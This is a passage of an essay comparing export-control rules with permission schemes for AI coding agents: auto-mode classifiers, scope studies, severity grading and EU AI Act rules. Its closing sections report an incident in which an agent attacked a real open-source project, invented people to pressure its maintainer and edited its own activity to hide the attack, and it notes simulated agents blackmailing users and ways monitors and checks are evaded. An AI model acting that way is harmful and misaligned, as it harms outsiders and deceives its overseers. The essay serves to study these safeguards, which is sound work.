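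The lowest tier allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with narrow actions that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad advance approvals, such as permission to run any command. The middle tier allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tools from MCP servers, goes to a classifier. The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking. Only the actions flagged by this check go to a slower one, in which the model reasons before deciding.

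The lower tiers sort actions purely by type. The classifier also begins with a list, of more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for instance by turning off logs
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an unknown source
- skipping a review or interfering with other people's work

The classifier then checks for exceptions, which allow harmless actions that happen to match a rule. For example, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists and upload changes to the branch it is working on. Last, the classifier checks whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it, even if it serves the user's goal, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The classifier receives the user's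 messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wants it to judge what the agent did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user permits it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add other actions to this "hard deny" category.

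### "Clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate version of a project that programmers can change without affecting the main one. Some branches exist only on one person's computer, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

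Under auto mode, the listing should pass because it changes nothing. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier, where it matches the rules against irreversible loss and interfering with shared work. The exception for uploading changes to the agent's own branch doesn't cover deleting other branches. The user's request for a clean-up doesn't clearly authorize the deletion either, because the user named no branches and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier should therefore block the command.

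After the block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, such as showing the user which branches it proposes to delete. If the user replies "yes, delete those four from the server", the same command is authorized and should go through. A delete-branch tool on an MCP server would be labeled destructive both before and after that reply.

However, the user who gives permission may not own the branches. The classifier can judge whether the agent is keeping to the request, but the request doesn't show whether one of the four branches belongs to a colleague. The vulnerability search has the same problem, because what the user calls "my code" may belong to someone else. Auto mode mainly protects users from their own agents, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards against intruders.

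### Where a harmful end comes from

Under export law, the concern is whether the buyer has a harmful purpose, because goods such as pumps can't make plans. An AI agent, however, can cause harm even when an honest user gives it a harmless instruction. The table adapts the branch example to show four possible sources of the harm.

| Source | Example | Does comparing the action with the request help? |
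|---|---|---|
| The user | A resentful employee tells the agent to delete a colleague's branches | No, because the action matches the request |
| Planted instructions | A web page that the agent reads tells it to delete the branches | Yes, because the user never asked for this |
| A mistake | The agent thinks the shared branches belong to the user, or tidies up more than the user wanted | Yes, if the request makes its limits clear |
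| The model | The agent deletes the branches to serve a goal of its own | Yes, because the user never asked for this |

Anthropic divides mistakes into honest misunderstandings and overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. It tuned the classifier to these two because it had real examples of them. In March it said it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests for this before each release. Stein cites cases of agents deleting live databases by mistake, and simulations in which misaligned agents blackmailed their users.

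With each of the last three sources, the agent's command goes beyond the request, so the classifier can block the action without working out which source is behind it. This gives it an advantage over an export official, who has to find out what a buyer intends. A malicious user requires a different safeguard, such as the identity checks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access schemes.

The evidence on planted instructions is encouraging, though it is better evidence that the models resist them than that auto mode stops them. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were very few for it to stop.

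### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, used to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The second was 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
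|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces interruptions from about 850 in 10,000 calls to about 40, but it lets through more than twice as many of the overeager actions. Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a wide safety margin, but here it accepted more misses to avoid interrupting people. An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, and most users would not tolerate having one in twelve blocked. A wrongly blocked call also does fairly little harm, because the agent usually finds another way. Auto mode stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

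Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". It is based on about nine actions out of 52. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. The sample of leaks is larger, but Anthropic generated them, so they may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

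Anthropic also tried a version that received the tool calls but none of the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. This comes close to directly testing item-based classification, since the actions were the same and only the information about the user's wishes changed. The user's messages allow the classifier to approve a deletion the user wants, but the classifier can also misinterpret them. Anthropic published no error rates for this version, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

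### Requests with unstated limits

Outside researchers found that auto mode did much worse on vaguer tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but its limits were not, like "clean up old branches". Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to expect. The tiers partly explain this, since 37% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never sees. Among the actions it did see, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since ordinary work contains far fewer requests of this kind.

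Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to find out why such checks fail. They recorded what three coding agents did and found 143 actions that went too far. For 132 of these, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent could delete only test files that belonged to the user and to a particular component, and gave the same recorded actions to the same checkers again.

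| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which tuning a classifier rarely achieves. A more capable checker model did not have this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten to one only because it declined to answer in the slower check, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the limits stated, none attempted anything out of bounds in 384 runs.

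Under Anthropic's own standard, whatever the user hasn't authorized is unauthorized, so the checker should have blocked these actions or asked. They therefore count as misses, even though nobody told the checker the rule. A more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the test's answer key. A real user would have to think of the right limits beforehand, and a user who could do that reliably might not have written an instruction as vague as "clean up old branches".

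### Auto mode and human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people reviewing permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

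The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. A classifier with written rules is also better suited to clearly dangerous commands than to vague clean-up tasks. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer would have blocked a harmless one. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap fits what happens in ordinary use, where people now approve 97% of permission requests. By November auto mode was the default for interactive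 sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of these plans. Many of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety, but the rate still suggests that human attention is more useful on a few large decisions than on hundreds of small ones.

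### Judging a whole task

Some violations don't show up in any single command. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks an agent to give a contractor access for one afternoon. The agent grants the access, as it should, but never removes it. No reviewer of individual tool calls could block this, because the harm comes from a call the agent failed to make.

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a family of small models that judge the whole record of a task. They check whether the agent kept to its authorized goal, stayed within its permissions and carried out the duties its actions created, such as removing temporary access. An agent fails the permissions check if it relies on a permission that has expired or an approval the user has withdrawn. The laboratory's categories also cover agents that ignore a request to stop or claim that a failed action succeeded.

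To test this, the laboratory built 1,000 task records with an average of 49 tool calls each, compared with fewer than seven in the earlier collections it lists. It reports that its models judge agents' safety better than much larger ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The records are synthetic, so the models may do worse on the messier records of real work. Judging a finished record is also too late to prevent any of the actions in it, and the laboratory trained a separate model to judge each step as it happens.

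### Grading actions by severity

An action is either authorized or not, but unauthorized actions differ greatly in how much harm they do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades them on a seven-level scale according to whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people, and whether it gives anyone new powers. Level 0 means no harm, and level 1 means that a control blocked the attempt. A reversible action that affects only the user is level 2, and an irreversible one is level 3. Level 4 covers effects on other people or shared systems, such as deleting a team's branches. Level 5 covers granting someone access, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

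Owiredu-Ashley applied the severity scale to 410 runs in a simulated office, where planted instructions were meant to divert the agent. One defence removed risky tools, including the one for sending email. It cut the success rate of attacks on the model GPT-4o mini from 40% to zero by the usual count. Using the severity scale, Owiredu-Ashley found one run in which the agent had still reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The defence had not removed the calendar tool, and the usual count included only emails.

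Three leading models graded a sample of the runs from plain descriptions and agreed closely with a rule-based program. But all three scored every level 6 chain as level 4, because they scored the worst single step and did not account for the escalation. The program needed the attacker's goal as input to distinguish a planted email from one the user wanted, and nobody would supply that goal in real use.

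Anthropic has graded severity and authorization separately, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database corresponds to a harm score of 7. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

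Codex's checker uses both its authorization rating and its risk rating to decide whether to approve an action, and one can override the other. In one of the runs with stated limits, Yang and colleagues found 30 actions that the checker had rated poorly authorized and medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. That may be sensible for a user's own scratch files, but a colleague whose branch was deleted would probably want to have been asked first, even if somebody could restore it.

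## How the cases compare and where each scheme fails

The four export cases and the four agent schemes classify different things on different evidence, and their usual mistakes follow from those choices.

| Case | What gets a class | Who decides | Main evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all rules | The use of any good | The exporter, or officials by letter | The buyer's answers, red flags, intelligence | Allows a sale with a good cover story |
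| Chip limits | The chip | Officials set the limit and the maker applies it | Measured performance | Allows a chip redesigned to fit under the limit |
| Intrusion-software control | The software, then its recipient and use | The exporter, under rules that governments agree | What the program does, then the recipient's role | Covers defenders' tools along with spyware |
| June 2026 order | A whole model | The Commerce Department | An unpublished evaluation | Blocks almost everyone |
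| Anthropic's four categories | The request | A classifier | The text of the exchange | Blocks honest testers |
| OpenAI's Daybreak tiers | The user | OpenAI | Identity checks and an application | Lets an approved user attack a system without permission |
| MCP labels | The tool | The tool's author | The author's own description | Misses harm from combining safe tools |
| Auto mode | The single action | A classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Treats a vague request as permission |

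Only the chip limits use evidence that a laboratory can check, and that evidence contains no information about the buyer. Schemes that consider purpose or permission get much of their evidence from the person requesting the good or action, who may be lying. It's hard to rank the schemes from the table alone because the errors in the last column differ so much in severity. For example, blocking an exploit may delay a hired tester by an afternoon, which is far less harmful than allowing one that makes a hospital lose its records.

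### A simple model of the costs

Suppose a company receives many requests of one kind, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". It can allow them all, ban the action, or check each user's purpose. The best choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of requests that are harmful
- H, the harm from allowing a harmful request
- u, the share of H that a refusal prevents, which is low when the intruder can simply use another tool
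- B, the cost of blocking a benign request
- s, the share of harmful requests that the purpose check catches
- f, the share of benign requests that the check wrongly blocks

| Rule | Average loss per request |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | p·u·H |
| Ban the action | (1 − p)·B |
| Check the purpose | p·(1 − s)·u·H + (1 − p)·f·B |

The harm that would happen anyway is the same under every rule, so the model leaves it out. In the last row, the first term is the harm done by intruders who pass the check, and the second is the loss to honest users who fail it.

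This example uses illustrative rates, not measured ones. If 0.1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, there are 100 harmful requests and 99,900 benign ones. A check that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the benign ones stops 90 harmful requests and 4,995 benign ones, so more than 98% of the requests it blocks are benign.

This check can be the best of the three rules even though most of the requests it blocks are benign. It beats allowing everything if the harm from the 90 intruder requests it blocks would outweigh the cost of 4,995 wrongful blocks, which happens when u·H is more than about 56 times B. It beats a ban if the harm from the ten intruder requests it misses is smaller than the cost of blocking the 94,905 benign requests it lets through, which happens when u·H is less than about 9,490 times B. If a wrongful block costs $10, the check is therefore the best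 rule when refusing an intruder prevents between roughly $560 and $94,900 of harm.

If intruders learn to evade the check and it catches only 30% of them, the range in which it is the best rule shrinks to between about 167 and 1,356 times B. The next table gives the total loss from 100,000 requests, in multiples of B, for three levels of preventable harm.

| u·H as a multiple of B | Allow everything | Ban the action | Check that catches 90% | Check that catches 30% |
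|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 99,900 | 5,995 | 11,995 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 99,900 | 54,995 | 354,995 |
| 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 99,900 | 204,995 | 1,404,995 |

Evasion weakens the check and changes the best rule in the two upper rows. When the harm is small, the weakened check isn't worth the trouble it causes, and the company should allow everything. When the harm is 5,000 times B, the company should go back to a ban. In the bottom row, a ban is best even if nobody evades the check. More generally, a purpose check can be the best rule only if it stops a larger share of harmful requests than of benign ones, because a check that stopped 5% of each would be no better than refusing requests at random.

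The share of requests that are harmful matters as much as the quality of the check. Suppose 90% of the people who ask for a certain kind of ransomware are criminals. The same check, catching 90% of them, would beat a ban only if refusing a criminal prevented about as much harm as blocking an honest user causes, or less. A ban is clearly better there, and it doesn't require investigating anyone. Vulnerability searches are at the other extreme, since honest programmers make most of those requests.

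Uplift alone can change which of the three rules is best for an action. Let H be $100,000 and B be $10. If no other tool can do the work, u is 1 and a ban is best. If half the refused intruders would succeed with a rival model, u falls to 0.5 and the check becomes best. If 99.5% of them would, u falls to 0.005 and the company may as well allow everything. The same arithmetic applies to an exporter whose customers can buy the good from a foreign supplier.

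### What the model leaves out

The check takes time, even for people who pass it. If every honest user loses a tenth of B by answering its questions, the total loss is 9,990 B, twice the loss from wrongful blocks. The preventable harm then has to exceed about 167 times B for the check to be better than allowing everything. American exporters face a similar loss while they wait for a licence.

The harmful share also depends on the company's policy, because a reputation for asking no questions will attract intruders and identity checks will deter some of them before they make a request. The model treats a hundred harms of $50,000 as equal to one of $5 million, although a company may care much more about avoiding the single disaster. B can also be large. If a blocked search leaves a flaw in place and an intruder finds it later, B includes the damage from the break-in.

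Measuring s is difficult too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety tests ranked twelve models and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Those tests compare models rather than purpose checks, but a check's results also vary with the test. Auto mode missed 17% of one set of bad actions and 70% of another. A company whose check caught 90% of last year's intruders therefore wouldn't know what share it would catch next year.

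### The five evasions, with agents

Each method that buyers have used against export controls has a version for agents.

| Method | With an agent | What it defeats | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the item | The user seeks the same result in other words or through a more general tool | A list of actions, or tool labels | Judge what the action would do |
| Split the order | The user spreads a task over several requests or accounts | A check on one request at a time | Keep records and review whole tasks |
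| Misstate the purpose | An intruder describes stolen code as his own | A purpose check | Ask for evidence from the owner |
| Interpose a buyer | An approved customer relays a stranger's requests | A check on users | Monitor approved accounts |
| Buy the service instead of the good | An intruder orders a list of flaws instead of access to the model | A rule on who may use the model | Check who owns the code |

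Nvidia had to manufacture a new chip each time it changed the item, whereas an agent's user can reword a request in seconds and may lose nothing. A list of actions therefore has to describe effects, such as copying customer records to an outside server, because each effect can be achieved in too many ways to list.

Checks on single steps are generally vulnerable to splitting. Researchers have found that a harmful task can pass when it is divided into innocent-looking parts, even if the whole task would not. Keeping records helps, but it is the remedy honest customers like least.

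A stranger who plants instructions in an email or web page is interposing a buyer in an unusual way. The honest user becomes the front company without knowing it, much as Scomi did in Khan's network. Verifying the user's identity doesn't help, because the user is who they claim to be. Auto mode can catch the planted instructions but not a lying user, and an identity check is more useful against a lying user. A company that faces both dangers needs both checks and will get false positives from each.

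Buying the service is probably the hardest method to stop without hurting the service's intended users. As with Claude Security, the owner of the code and an intruder who stole it would request the same list of flaws. Withholding exploits from both only partly solves the problem.

### Where a hosted agent differs from a shipped pump

An exporter rarely learns what happens to a pump after delivery, but a company that hosts an agent on its own servers can watch every tool call that passes through them, has the logs, and can close the account. Government officials see less than the host does. SIPRI notes that transfers of AI models and training data are almost always intangible, which makes them much less visible to export authorities, who may need digital forensics to prove a violation.

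Watching also gives a weak check more than one chance to catch an intruder. If the check catches 30% of an intruder's requests and each request is an independent trial, it has about an 83% chance of catching the intruder at least once in five requests. The trials won't be fully independent, because an intruder who finds a wording that works will reuse it. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-positive rate, about 23% of honest users would be blocked at least once in five requests, so closing an account after the first alarm would be a mistake.

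Li and colleagues point out that a filter can still remove a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but nobody can unsend an email or reverse every payment. An agent may complete such an action within seconds and base its next step on the result, and by then the host can only prevent further harm. Export officials have a similar difficulty with checks after shipment, but they have weeks to consider a licence beforehand.

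An agent's purpose can also change partway through a task. An export licence records the end use that the buyer stated at the start, and a product such as a pump can't change that use by itself. An agent keeps making choices, and it can lose the instructions meant to restrict them. When a long task fills the agent's working memory, the software usually replaces earlier messages with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that this routine step may silently drop a condition such as "confirm before acting", and cite incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. This can happen without an attacker. A company can reduce the risk by storing the limits in separate checking software, which the summary doesn't affect.

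None of the host's advantages apply to models with published weights, and export law offers little help because it generally exempts published software. The decision about such a model therefore has to come before release, when nobody knows who will use it or for what. At that point, almost the only option is an item-based judgement of the model's abilities.

### The EU AI Act and purposes fixed in advance

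The European Union's AI Act instead settles a product's purpose before the product reaches the market. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

The rules for systems depend on their "intended purpose", which Article 3 of the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documents. With some exceptions for minor roles, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing and border control. AI used as a safety component in regulated products can also be high-risk, under Annex I. Annex III is a list like the Commerce Control List, but its entries are end uses.

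This works well for a product with one job. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can look up hiring in Annex III and test the software before selling it. It doesn't have to guess what each buyer intends, because the use is high-risk even when the intent is good.

A general-purpose agent fits much less well. Suppose the owner of the web shop bought an agent for programming, but now gives it a folder of job applications and asks for the best five. The agent's provider never intended this use and has changed nothing, but the agent is now screening applicants. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. This makes some sense, since she alone chose the use. But the rule seems designed for companies that repurpose a product deliberately,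 and she may take on a software maker's duties by making a single request.

The provider could avoid the problem by excluding hiring in its instructions, though that might shift responsibility to customers without stopping any of them. Annex III also doesn't cover searching a web shop's code for vulnerabilities, the example used throughout the agent schemes. The owner, the tester and the intruder would therefore all fall outside the high-risk rules, even though other laws forbid the intruder's break-in.

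The rules for general-purpose models fill part of this gap. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can rebut this. Otherwise, the provider has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American rule that the Trump administration abandoned, and it shares that threshold's weakness as a measure of ability. But crossing it leads to an evaluation instead of a licence requirement, so misclassifying a model does less harm.

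People disagree about whether this structure suits agents. The 2024 text has no separate category for them. Its defenders can argue that the model rules cover the underlying abilities, the system rules cover sensitive uses, and the repurposing rule covers everyone in between. The objection is that users choose an agent's purpose one task at a time, long after the provider has written its documents. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) instead suggests classifying agents into five levels by how much they do without human control. Liability would stay mostly with the user at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of it at the highest, where the agent decides and acts with minimal intervention. Interface takes the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driver's seat from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself.

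Classifying agents by autonomy helps decide who should pay when nobody intended the harm, a question that purpose-based rules handle badly. It is less useful for deciding which actions to allow, because a fully autonomous agent that sorts holiday photographs is less dangerous than a closely supervised one that writes exploits. An agent's level can also change with a setting. Claude Code, for example, runs with human approval in one mode and with a classifier in another.

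Nobody will see how the high-risk rules work for agents for some time, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the required standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They are already being tested, since the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

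### An authorized attack that reached a real target

One recent incident began with a user that almost any scheme would have approved, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well AI models can hack. In July 2026 it asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities.

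In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

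An export official would probably have approved this test on all three grounds. The end user was a government testing body, the end use was safety research, and the item, the ability to hack, was what the test examined. Many of the agent's actions were also of a kind that AISI had authorized. Writing code to break into a computer was part of the task on the simulated network but an attack when the computer belonged to somebody else. The difference was the target, which is closest to destination in export control.

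AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. That explains part of the behaviour, but AISI saw it even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When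 the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 samples. An explicit limit worked far better than facts from which the agent could have inferred one, as Yang and colleagues found with coding agents. Still, three failures in 25 is a lot for such a plain instruction.

The agent also justified the attack with faulty reasoning of its own, though nobody had lied to it about the purpose. It often treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI character in the exercise, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A monitor that relied on the agent's reasoning would have been in the same position as a pump seller who hears a plausible story about a waterworks.

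Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cyber tests, and tried various safeguards on three of them. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. Auto mode's classifiers, which don't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but under a broad rule that would also have stopped much of the authorized testing, which is why evaluators switch them off. Three incidents are too few to rank the safeguards.

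Other models behave this way too. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer Claude models more often suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

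AISI's security team discovered the original attack through general monitoring, about three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on which outside addresses an agent can reach. The address controls don't require anyone to judge the agent's purpose or believe its reasoning. They suit a test in which AISI built the whole target. They would also keep the web shop's hired tester from reaching other sites if somebody entered the right address, but the company running the agent would still need to see the contract to know which address that is.
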